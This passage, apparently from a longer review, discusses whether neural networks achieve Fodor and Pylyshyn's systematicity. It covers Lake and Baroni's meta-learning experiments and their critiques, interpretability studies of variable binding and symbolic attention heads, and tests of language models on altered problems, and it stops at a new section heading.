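Ito and colleagues made a transformer generalise by building more structure into it. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept a standard transformer and changed the tasks it was trained on. They presented the result as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued that networks can't explain why anyone who understands one sentence also understands its recombinations.

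They call their method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). In meta-learning, a network works through many small tasks and gets better at learning new ones, whereas in ordinary training it learns one task from many examples. Each task, or episode, has its own miniature language, and the network has to respond to new instructions in it after seeing some study examples.

### One episode, worked through

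Lake and Baroni gave the following language to both people and the network, changing the words and colours between participants. The table shows seven of its 14 study examples.

| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| dax | yellow |
| fep | red |
| blicket | pink |
| gazzer | green |
| dax wif | yellow yellow yellow |
| blicket zup fep | pink red pink |
| dax kiki blicket | pink yellow |

*Wif* repeats the colour before it three times, *zup* puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and *kiki* swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. Longer study examples indicate that *kiki* applies last.

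*Gazzer* appears only on its own, so even "gazzer wif" puts it in a position the learner has never seen. A harder query is "gazzer zup fep kiki dax wif". The part before *kiki* gives green red green, and the part after it gives yellow yellow yellow. Swapping them gives yellow yellow yellow green red green, which is two colours longer than any output in the study examples.

The network never practised this particular language. Its training worked like this:

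1. A program invents a language with four colour words and three function words, and writes study examples and queries in it.
2. The transformer receives the study examples and a query as a single input, and outputs a sequence of colours.
3. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to make the target answer more probable.
4. The program moves on to another language, in which the same words mean different things. In one training episode, *kiki* means blue and *fep* does the swapping.

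Because the meanings keep changing, the network gains nothing by storing them in its weights. It has to work them out from the study examples each time. After training the network on 100,000 different episodes, each used many times, Lake and Baroni froze its weights and tested it on the language above.

### People and the network on the same test

Twenty-five people learned the language online, with the study examples still on screen during the test. They gave the correct output 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when it was longer than any they had studied. In about a quarter of their errors, they gave one colour for each word, as if *wif* were the name of a colour.

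An ordinary transformer trained on the 14 study examples got every query wrong in all ten runs. With MLC, the best of ten runs got every query right, and Lake and Baroni report an average accuracy of 92.9%.

Lake and Baroni also wanted the network to make the mistakes people make, so they replaced the correct answer with a humanlike error in a fifth of the training queries. When they sampled the network's answers instead of always taking the most probable one, 82.4% were correct. This is close to the human figure, but they had chosen the share of training errors to match it. The kinds of error matched less well, since 56.3% of the network's errors gave one colour per word, compared with 24.4% of people's.

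In a second experiment, 29 people guessed the outputs of seven instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words. Lake and Baroni trained networks on some people's guesses and tested how well the networks predicted other people's.

They compared models by the logarithm of the probability each one gave to people's actual answers. Scores closer to zero are better.

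| Model | Learning from examples | Guessing without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | −1,926.5 | −1,547.0 |
| Ordinary transformer | −1,264.7 | not tested |
| Exact rules with random slips | −538.8 | not tested |
| Symbolic model with human biases | −357.2 | −1,008.5 |
| MLC, correct answers only | −496.9 | −1,218.3 |
| MLC, humanlike answers | −358.1 | −693.1 |
| MLC, one network for both tasks | −349.2 | −635.7 |

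The symbolic model with human biases does about as well as MLC on learning from examples. MLC does clearly better at guessing without examples, where it could learn from other people's guesses and the symbolic model could not. The comparison therefore shows that MLC is a flexible way to model human answers, but not that people lack symbolic rules.

### Practice on SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni made episodes from the SCAN commands and COGS sentences by shuffling the meanings of words, so *jump* might mean "walk" in one episode and "look" in the next. Accuracy rose from 0.7% to 99.8% on SCAN's "jump" test and from 93.9% to 99.1% on the 18 lexical cases of COGS.

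The shuffling supplies part of the solution. In COGS, the program shuffled meanings separately within common nouns, names and certain classes of verb, so the network practised treating the members of each class alike. The program also occasionally replaced a common noun with a name, so the network practised using one where it had seen the other. Lake and Baroni suggest that a learner could discover these classes from the contexts words occur in, and Elman's network had done something similar.

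Shuffling words gives a network no practice with new sentence structures or greater lengths. MLC, the network mentioned earlier that scored zero on the structural cases of COGS, also got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences.

### Does the network behave systematically?

The dispute over MLC mixes three questions: whether a network can behave systematically at all, whether it does so beyond the range of tasks it was trained on, and whether its architecture explains why we should expect systematicity. For a given network, the answer could be yes to the first question and no to the other two.

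Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, ran one of Lake and Baroni's trained networks ten times on each query in its 200 validation episodes. In the three worst episodes, it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst one, it confused a word meaning "twice" with a word meaning "thrice". The only study example with the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice", but several other examples made the meaning of the word for "thrice" clear, so a careful reader could have worked out the difference.

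These were the worst of 200 episodes, and a typical run of MLC scored about 95% on the whole set. Woydt and colleagues also seem to have used the version trained to make humanlike errors, so we would expect some mistakes, though not this many.

They also found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes use a combination of function rules that had already occurred in training, if one ignores the specific words and colours. A network could therefore do well by recognising a familiar set of rules and working out which word goes with which rule or colour. This weakens the validation score as evidence of generalisation. It matters less for the test people took, because Lake and Baroni had excluded that test's language from training under any relabelling of its words and colours.

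Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examined the test language itself, using the version of the network trained only on correct answers. They kept the study examples, wrote 100 random new queries and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the queries right under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none.

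Changing a single word could make the network fail. In the words of the episode above, it could answer "gazzer zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which was in the original test. When Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the first *gazzer* to *dax*, it gave the intended answer in only 46% of the assignments. The figure rises to 70% if answers based on another way of grouping the words also count as correct.

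Accuracy on this query also depended on the colour of the word that had appeared only on its own. It was 62% for green and 16% for yellow, although the rules treat all colours alike.

Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a direct reply to either critique. Lake suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that they shuffle the study examples, in case the fixed order had caused the failure. Shuffling raised accuracy from 46% to 64%, but accuracy still differed by colour, at 41% for yellow and 76% for red. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the order of the examples shouldn't matter either.

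MLC clearly makes a transformer much more systematic, since ordinary training produced no correct answers. But the original ten queries made the network look more reliable than it is. Neither group of critics gave its new queries to people, who also make mistakes, so their results don't show how far the network falls short of human performance. It would still be surprising if people's accuracy fell sharply whenever the word meant yellow.

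### Does it do so beyond what it practised?

Every function word in training had a rule that produced between two and eight colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "repeat three times" with other numbers of repetitions. The network couldn't learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to repeat it once, which leaves it unchanged. It failed on these rules even when the query was one of the study examples and it only had to copy the answer.

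Nine repetitions also require a longer answer than any in training, so that failure may be another case of poor length generalisation. Length can't explain the failure with one repetition. It also can't explain why a new network trained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, despite having practised rules of length three and five.

Lake and Baroni had reported a more encouraging result. MLC learned 26 rules absent from training with over 99% accuracy. One rule turned two colours, A and B, into B B B A B B A B. All 26 had length eight, a length that had appeared in training, and the queries applied each rule to single colour words. The two results are compatible because the network can learn a new arrangement of a familiar size but not a simple rule of an unfamiliar size.

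The network also has a fixed vocabulary of eight words and six colours, all of which occur in training, so every word in the test is inside what Marcus called the training space. Completing "a blicket is a ..." requires outputting a new symbol if *blicket* has its own unit, and Lake and Baroni acknowledge that their network can't output new symbols. They suggest adding a mechanism that points to a symbol in the study examples and copies it.

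The two sides disagree less on this question than their papers' titles suggest. Lake and Baroni wrote in 2023 that MLC works when a new episode resembles the practised ones, even if its queries differ from its study examples. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, added that a network trained to recombine in one kind of problem will probably not do so in a very different kind. With meta-learning, the training distribution is made up of whole languages rather than individual sentences, but the network still has trouble outside it.

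Goodale and Mascarenhas prefer an older method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few updates. Since the weights can still change, a developer can add new words later. Irie and Lake had compared the two approaches in 2024 and argued that MLC's approach learns the whole learning procedure, not just a starting point, and often works better than MAML if the network is powerful enough. MAML may also depend on the structure of its training tasks. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that MAML speeds up a transformer's learning by fitting the starting weights to the symbolic constraints of a particular domain.

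Broader practice might also help. Irie and Lake note that ordinary text often introduces a new term and soon uses it in a new combination, so language models get some of this practice without anyone designing it. In 2023 GPT-4 answered 58% of the queries in Lake and Baroni's test correctly, but only 14% when the examples were in random order. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite the 58% as evidence against this idea, but a result from such an old model is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

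### Does it explain why minds are systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why systematic minds are the rule, not whether a network could be built to behave like one.

Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store them as a list and use all four perfectly. But if every speaker of the language has all four, the list doesn't explain why nobody has just three. Analysing the sentences into two terms and a relation does explain it, because anyone who has those parts can form every combination.

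By this standard, MLC's architecture explains very little. The ordinary transformer that got every query wrong had essentially the same architecture, so the difference must come from training. Lake and Baroni say this too, and consider it a strength that systematicity comes from practice instead of being built in.

Practice could be a different kind of explanation for systematicity. If everyone grows up having to use new words in new combinations, they might all become systematic, whatever their brains were like at first. Irie and Lake cite evidence that preschool children, but not infants, can combine functions they have learned separately. But Lake and Baroni accept that their training procedure is not a realistic model of childhood, and Irie and Lake knew of no successful model trained on episodes that resemble a child's experience.

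The practice material for MLC's episodes came from programs with explicit rules and variables, except in the guessing experiment, which used people's answers. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) accept that networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, which they take to include natural language. They propose that symbols describe the problem a mind has to solve, while networks describe how it solves it. This differs from Fodor and Pylyshyn's view of networks as mere implementation, because Griffiths and colleagues think the mind only approximates the symbol system. Their proposal does not explain why human languages are systematic enough to provide the practice.

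Researchers had the same disagreement about explanation in the 1990s. Kenneth Aizawa denied that a network built by Hadley and Michael Hayward provided a basis for explaining systematicity in understanding a limited range of sentences. In *Explaining Systematicity* (1997), Hadley argued that it did.

A trained network's mechanism may offer a more specific explanation than its architecture. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) traces how a smaller transformer solved similar episodes with 98% accuracy. Suppose that A means red, B means blue, D means pink, and the output for "A S D" is "pink red". To answer "B S A", attention heads label blue as belonging to the first word of the question and red to the third. Other heads use the example to identify the output order, which is the third word's colour followed by the first's. The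 network matches the labels to this order and outputs "red blue".

The labels work much like variables, since the same steps apply whichever colour a position holds. That would explain why this network can answer "A S B" if it can answer "B S A", but not why training produces such a mechanism. Training also may not fully separate the steps from the colours. In the larger network that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested, the colour itself still affected the answer.

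## 2023 to 2026: looking for variables inside trained networks

Tang and colleagues found something like variables inside one small transformer. Other researchers have looked for variables in large language models and in networks trained from scratch, where the researchers could vary the design and training data. They mainly change a network's internal activity and check whether its answers change as they would if that activity held a variable.

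### How attention copies a word it has no rule for

Marcus's recurrent network could not complete "a blicket is a ...", because training on *rose* and *tulip* did nothing for the weights that predicted *blicket*. A transformer can complete it by copying *blicket* from earlier in the sentence. At position $i$, an attention head outputs

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value of token $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its share of attention, so a head that attends almost entirely to one token outputs nearly that token's value. The head computes every value with the same weights, so it can pass on *blicket* the same way as *rose*.

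The head also has to find the right token. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) describes a common mechanism called an induction head, which needs at least two layers of attention. If B followed A earlier in the text, the induction head predicts B when A appears again. In "a blicket is a", it works as follows.

1. In an early layer, a head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for *blicket* now includes the information that it came after *a*.
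2. In a later layer, a head at the final *a* searches for a token that came after an earlier *a*. It finds *blicket* and copies it to the output.

Neither step uses a weight reserved for *blicket*, so the head has a general way of copying. But it would make the same prediction after "a blicket bit a", so it does not implement the rule that everything is itself.

Marcus's 1998 argument assumed that a network learns separate weights for each word. In a transformer, all tokens pass through the same weights, so training on an example about roses also changes how an attention head treats blickets. For a similar reason, the proof by Brugiapaglia and colleagues does not apply to transformers. It requires that swapping Y and Z in second position makes no difference to the learner. A transformer uses the same embedding for Y in both positions, so YY produces two matching vectors and YZ does not. An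 attention head can respond to the match by comparing queries with keys.

Sharing does not completely remove the difficulty, because each token still has its own embedding. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) restricts Marcus's result to networks that represent each item by its own adjustable parameters, and an embedding is a set of such parameters. A head can still copy the vector of a token that never occurs in training, but training has not shaped that vector into a form the rest of the network can easily decode.

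In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) compares attention to Smolensky's scheme, with keys as roles and values as fillers. The query specifies a role, and the head returns its filler. The match is approximate, so if several keys resemble the query, the head returns a blend of their values, and the network may confuse one variable with another.

### Binding identifiers

When a text mentions several people, a model must keep track of which description belongs to whom. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that language models do this with vectors called binding identifiers. Suppose a model reads that Alice is friendly and Bob is tall. It adds one identifier to its representations of *Alice* and *friendly*, and a different one to those of *Bob* and *tall*. To say what Bob is like, it retrieves the description that has the same identifier as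 Bob.

Smolensky's method needed multiplication to keep track of who loves whom, but addition is enough here because each word has its own vector and the identifier only has to label that vector.

Feng and Steinhardt found that random vectors do not work as identifiers, but many points on the line through two working identifiers do. They also found that models reliably distinguish distant identifiers but have trouble telling nearby ones apart, whereas a computer distinguishes adjacent memory addresses as easily as distant ones.

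### Learning to follow assignments

Feng and Steinhardt studied models that had finished training. Wu, Geiger and Millière studied how binding develops during training in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on short programs. Each program had 16 assignments, such as `k=2`, `j=k` and `w=j`, and the model then had to give the value of one variable. In this example, *w* is 2. Finding the value could take up to four steps, and other chains of assignments served as distractors.

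During the first 800 training steps, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then jumped to 56% because the network relied on numbers in the first two lines, where long chains often began. Much later, accuracy jumped again, and it ended above 99.9% on new programs.

To trace how the network found the answer, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied part of the internal activity from one run into the other. If the network then gave the other program's answer, that part must have carried the number. In most programs, the number moved from one assignment in the chain to the next through successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network partly reused the same procedure.

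The network never dropped its early shortcut. When the number was on the first line, the network usually sent it straight to the end of the program, and the step-by-step method took over only when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues could trace the number only partway through the longest chains, so they have not fully explained how the network handles them. All the test programs came from the training distribution, with the same 26 letters and at most four steps. Each step takes place in a later layer, so a 12-layer network could not follow arbitrarily long chains this way.

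Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer a reason why binding appears late and suddenly. Let $s$ be the attention score of the token a head should use, and $A$ the share of attention it currently gets. The training signal for that score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

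where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $k$ runs over all the tokens. The signal is proportional to $A$, so a token that gets little attention also gets little training. If a semicolon scores 5 higher than the right variable, the variable's share is at most 0.7%. In a small transformer trained on code, attention stayed on symbols such as `=` and `;` at first, and accuracy rose sharply once it moved to the variables. When Zhao and Du trained larger models with an objective that directly favoured the right links, performance on binding tasks improved more than twice as much as with ordinary training.

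Exoo and colleagues tested whether learned binding extends to new cases. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b is 17, a is 42, what is 19 + b?", with sums that start again from 0 after 58. During training, some variables never appeared first in the sum, so the network might see 14 + b but never b + 14. It correctly solved 99.6% of problems that put variables in positions where they had never appeared. It also solved 99.4% of problems with pairs of numbers it had never added together in training, either directly or through variables.

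To solve these problems, the network's first layer labelled each number with the name of its variable. In the second layer, attention used these labels to find the numbers for the variables in the sum, and passed them to the part of the network that adds. That part worked the same way whether the numbers came from variables or were written in the sum.

This is a small example of what Hadley called strong systematicity, and it contrasts with the failures on SCAN's "jump" test. However, the restricted variables still appeared in training, both in assignments and in the other position in the sum. The network also failed to generalise to new pairs of numbers if training covered less than about a quarter of all pairs.

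### Three kinds of attention head in Llama

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on the ABA and ABB patterns from the 1999 infant experiments. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, all made of randomly chosen English tokens. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of prompts.

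Yang and colleagues proposed that three kinds of attention head do most of the work.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the tokens within each example. In *lamp cup lamp*, the third token attends to the first because they match. The head then records that the third token has the same role as the first, with little information about lamps.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at the roles in the finished examples and predict the role of the missing token.
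3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it to the output.

To test this, the researchers had to separate a variable from the token that currently fills it. In a simplified prompt with one finished example, *lamp cup lamp, tree fish ...*, the model should answer *tree*. The researchers copied the activity of particular heads into this prompt from one of two other prompts.

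| Prompt that supplied the activity | Its own answer | New answer if the activity carries the role | New answer if it carries the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cup lamp lamp, fish tree ...* | *tree* | *fish* | *tree* |
| *lamp cup lamp, fish tree ...* | *fish* | *tree* | *fish* |

In the first row, both prompts have the answer *tree*, but it is the first item in one and the second item in the other. If copying the activity changes the answer to *fish*, the activity must have carried "second item" and not *tree*. In the second row, the role stays the same and the token changes.

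Activity in the early and middle layers mostly carried the role, and activity in the later layers carried the token. When the researchers disabled the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all the heads were disabled.

The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the ordinary induction heads, which copy literal sequences. Across all heads, scores for the two abilities correlated at only 0.13. Llama can therefore do more than repeat whatever followed a word the last time it appeared.

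The roles were not perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still contained some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a problem's subject matter affects how well language models reason about it, as it does for people in Wason's card task. They measured the effects of copying and disabling heads on only a few dozen prompts, all about this pair of patterns. Their results are good evidence about how Llama solves this task, but they don't show that it uses the same heads for other kinds of reasoning.

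### What makes a network develop them

Llama's training data are too large and varied for anyone to tell which part produced these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, therefore trained much smaller networks from scratch. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two tokens of a second, and the network had to supply the last token.

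They measured how far a network relied on an abstract role with an intervention on the third token, which is where ABA and ABB examples differ. They averaged the network's activity there over many ABA prompts, which gave a vector $\hat{e}_A$, and over ABB prompts made from the same tokens, which gave $\hat{e}_B$. Because the tokens were the same, they cancelled out of the difference between the averages. For a new ABA prompt, the researchers changed the activity $z$ at every layer to

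$$z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

and did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gave the answer that the other rule requires.

| What varied | Least diverse training | Flip rate | More diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | close to 100% |
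| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that could fill either role | none | near 0% | all | 98% |

With only 200 prompts, the networks did not learn the task. The networks in the other rows did well on ordinary test prompts, whatever their flip rate. A network with a small vocabulary, or with tokens that always filled the same role, could apparently succeed by learning about particular tokens. When Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles, networks with 100 tokens and fully biased training failed, but those with large vocabularies still succeeded.

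The third row is harder to interpret because the ten rules were also longer, with patterns such as ABCBA. More training could partly make up for a small vocabulary, since the flip rate rose long after accuracy had stopped improving. A transformer with half a million weights instead of 86 million had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it learned the task with 50 tokens, perhaps because it had too little capacity for the alternative.

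The importance of variety fits with Moisio and colleagues' finding about kinds of noun phrase. More surprisingly, Li and Webb found that the flip rate stayed at 90% or above when they removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, such as the separate queries, keys and values. Even without attention, a plain multilayer network with 17 million weights reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer.

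Marcus had argued that ordinary multilayer networks do not learn such rules, but his test used items from outside the training space. Li and Webb's test prompts were new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary, so their result answers him less directly than it seems to. With 5 million prompts and 10,000 tokens, each token would have appeared in about 2,000 training prompts.

The plain network also shared weights in a way that Marcus's networks did not. It used the same embedding for a token in every position and when choosing its output, so when training changed the embedding of *lamp* as a first item, it also affected *lamp* as a second item. The transformer that Li and Webb describe as having no weight sharing across positions still shared its attention weights and embeddings. None of the experiments tested a network without any sharing.

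Even so, memorisation can't explain the result. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows about 20 million billion prompts, so training covered only a tiny fraction of them. The network had learned a rule for recombining familiar tokens, without using attention.

It is less clear that the plain network had variables. It had no separate activity for the third token that Li and Webb could change, so they added the vector to its whole hidden state. A high flip rate then shows that the network represents the rule separately from the tokens, but not that it has a place that holds a value. Li and Webb say the network's mechanism is still an open question. Their transformers developed the symbol abstraction heads that Yang and colleagues had found in Llama, but not the symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, the transformers kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of one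 vector and gradually rotated that vector in a way that depended on the rule, which brought the right token to the output.

In a second experiment, networks read sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer *tall*. Both the transformer and the plain network developed binding identifiers, and swapping the identifiers changed the answer 100% of the time. That rate fell to 23% with a vocabulary of five and to 44% when every token always had the same role.

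### Replacing a network's representations with tensor products

Symbolic heads are only one part of a network. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested the broader claim that networks' representations have the form Smolensky proposed in 1990. They used a three-step method called DISCOVER.

1. They train a network on a task, such as reversing a list of letters, and record the vector it produces for each input.
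2. They choose a set of roles, such as each letter's position, and fit a tensor product formula to those vectors. The formula has one vector for each letter and one for each role, plus a final linear transformation.
3. They put the formula's vectors in place of the network's own and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answers.

A recurrent network still reversed at least 99.98% of lists correctly in every run when the roles gave each letter's position from both ends. The method failed when every letter had the same role, as it should, because reversing a list requires knowing the order. Roles based on the neighbouring letters, much like the encoding in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, also did worse, although the formula had 729 roles instead of 21. Roles based on position from both ends also worked well for plain multilayer networks and transformers.

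McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced its representations of the problem at every layer. When they used roles suited to each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

A good fit does not prove that the model uses the structure, so the researchers also edited the model's representations. To turn the list Q, M, Z into Q, M, U, they subtracted the formula's vector for "Z in third place" and added the one for "U in third place". They used the same method to move the adjective in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and GPT-OSS rewrote the sentence as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average.

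The formula might still work by storing each pairing separately, with one entry for *scientist* as subject and another for *scientist* as object. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairings while fitting it. For example, they fitted it to lists in which C never came third, then tested it on lists in which C did. A formula that represented which letters were present, but not where the withheld ones belonged, would get their order right only by chance, which is one time in six with three withheld pairings. DISCOVER did much better than chance for nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

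The network had been trained on these pairings, even though they were new to the formula. The test therefore shows that networks represent familiar pairings consistently, but not whether they can handle unfamiliar ones. McCoy and colleagues stress this limit because networks like those tested on COGS often fail when *hedgehog* appears in a new role.

They illustrate how both can be true with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector. The vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, is supposed to lie close to *queen*. But word2vec only stores these vectors in a table, so if *queen* had never occurred in training, its entry would be arbitrary. The regular arrangement comes from training on each word and doesn't extend to words that weren't in the training data. Something similar might happen with pairs of words and roles.

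### Networks with binding built in

Some researchers design networks so that binding doesn't depend on what training happens to produce. Taylor Webb and others introduced one such network, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), in 2020. Rocha and colleagues describe its memory as having two columns, one for representations of the items the network is given and one for abstract keys that act as variables. The part that learns the rule receives only the keys and how well items match, so the rules it learns apply to any item. ESBN applied learned rules almost perfectly to new items, including rules for ABA patterns.

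The Abstractor, a 2023 transformer variant that Webb also worked on, changes the attention formula. Queries and keys still come from the input, so a head can detect that two tokens match. But the values are a fixed set of learned vectors that don't depend on the tokens, so the output is the same for *wo fe wo* and *ga ti ga* as long as the matches are the same. Yang and colleagues based their idea of a symbol abstraction head on this design, and concluded that Llama had learned an approximate version of it.

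ESBN is designed to apply a rule to something absent from training, the case that Li and Webb left out, but it has been much less widely useful than the transformer. Its tasks all concern relations among a few items shown together, and Rocha and colleagues point out that they don't require chains of inference, such as inferring who is whose grandparent from facts about parents. The Abstractor's purely relational output also can't by itself determine which token to produce, so another part of the network has to recover the token, as retrieval heads do in Llama.

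### Are these really symbols?

Yang and colleagues see their results as partly supporting both sides of the old debate. Llama had no symbolic machinery built in, which counts against the claim that such machinery must be innate. But the model seems to have succeeded by developing some, which supports the claim that abstract reasoning depends on symbolic machinery.

McCoy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and reject both eliminative and strict implementational connectionism. They favour a position that Smolensky described in 1988, in which networks approximate a symbol system but never match it exactly. Their best evidence comes from the vector that GPT-OSS produces for the full stop at the end of a sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from this vector, and it got 71% of them exactly right. When they gave it DISCOVER's version of the vectors, it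 got 96% right, although it had never trained on those. DISCOVER's formula had apparently removed noise from a structure already in the vectors.

An approximate structure is also compatible with the proposal, in a 2025 paper by Griffiths and colleagues, that symbols describe the problem a mind solves and not necessarily how it solves it. They argued that symbol-like behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols inside the mind, because networks behave that way too. They said the case for internal symbols would need new evidence, perhaps from how networks produce the behaviour. McCoy and Webb both co-wrote the 2025 paper, and their later experiments provide some evidence of this kind. McCoy and colleagues now conclude that symbols matter to networks' internal processing as well as to their training. They do not claim this about people, because nobody has yet used DISCOVER on recordings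 of brain activity.

The experiments are strong evidence that these networks use at least some symbolic structure. Changing a role changed the answer as a symbolic description predicts, which would be unlikely if the description were only a convenient summary. It is less certain how extensive this structure is, because the researchers chose simple tasks and, with DISCOVER, supplied the roles themselves.

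Rocha and colleagues object that approximate binding isn't good enough outside the training distribution. They argue that a system generalises to new inputs only if the procedure it runs has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Multiplying a number by itself meets this condition for squares, while a ReLU network fitted to examples of squares does not. They apply the same standard to rules about people and objects. In their view, ESBN succeeds because its designers removed the fitted parts from the computation that has to generalise, and a network that has only learned to imitate a variable is not guaranteed to generalise. Small errors also add up, so a procedure that is right 99% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

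This seems too strict a condition for ever being right on new inputs. Exoo and colleagues' network was fitted to data and still handled almost all the new combinations they tried. Its answers are discrete, so its internal vectors don't have to be exact, only closer to the right answer than to any other. Computers represent 0 and 1 by voltages that are never exact, and their circuits restore each voltage to a standard level before the error can grow. Ito and colleagues built a similar correction into their transformers, which stayed accurate at 30 levels of nesting. An ordinary attention head has no such correction, so it can copy perfectly at the lengths it was trained on and still fail when a longer input spreads its attention over too many tokens.

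## 2020 to 2026: language models and the dispute over whether they reason beyond their data

Outsiders usually can't tell which cases are new to a large language model, because it was trained on much of the public web and developers rarely publish the training data.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Tom Brown and colleagues searched the model's training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17. GPT-3 solved about 80% of such sums, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. But it solved only about a quarter of four-digit additions and a tenth of five-digit ones, and its accuracy would not have fallen like this if it had learned a general rule for adding.

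A search of this kind finds only exact matches, so it misses a web page that states the same problem in other words or contains hundreds of problems of the same type. Researchers have therefore altered the details of familiar problems, changed a rule that nearly all the training text follows, invented new puzzles, and trained small models on data they control. Since 2026 they have also had a growing list of problems that AI solved before any person did.

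### Altered rules and altered problems

Column addition works the same way in every number base, so a procedure that treats the base as a variable should do as well in base 9 as in base 10. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 and 82 in base 9, where a column carries at nine. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on two-digit sums in different bases. It was nearly perfect in base 10 and much less accurate in base 9, though still far better than guessing, so what it had learned about addition transferred only partly to other bases.

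*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 problems from a standard collection of school mathematics into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for one small model but only 0.3 for GPT-4o, so the strongest models of the time had not simply memorised the originals.

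Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and the problem mentions that five of them are rather small. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and gave 185. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, lost 17.5 points on problems like this, and some smaller models lost more than 60. This looks like what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, since nearly every number in a school problem matters and a model that uses them all is usually right. Schoolchildren make similar mistakes, and the experiment did not include a human comparison.

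The leading models of late 2026 do much better on simple questions but still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

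Repetition alone would produce most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The result matters a lot to anyone who needs a task done correctly every time, but it is weak evidence that a changed question is harder for these models than the original. The errors had little to do with rules. Visual perception caused 73% of them, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The exam also does not measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong.

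### The Tower of Hanoi

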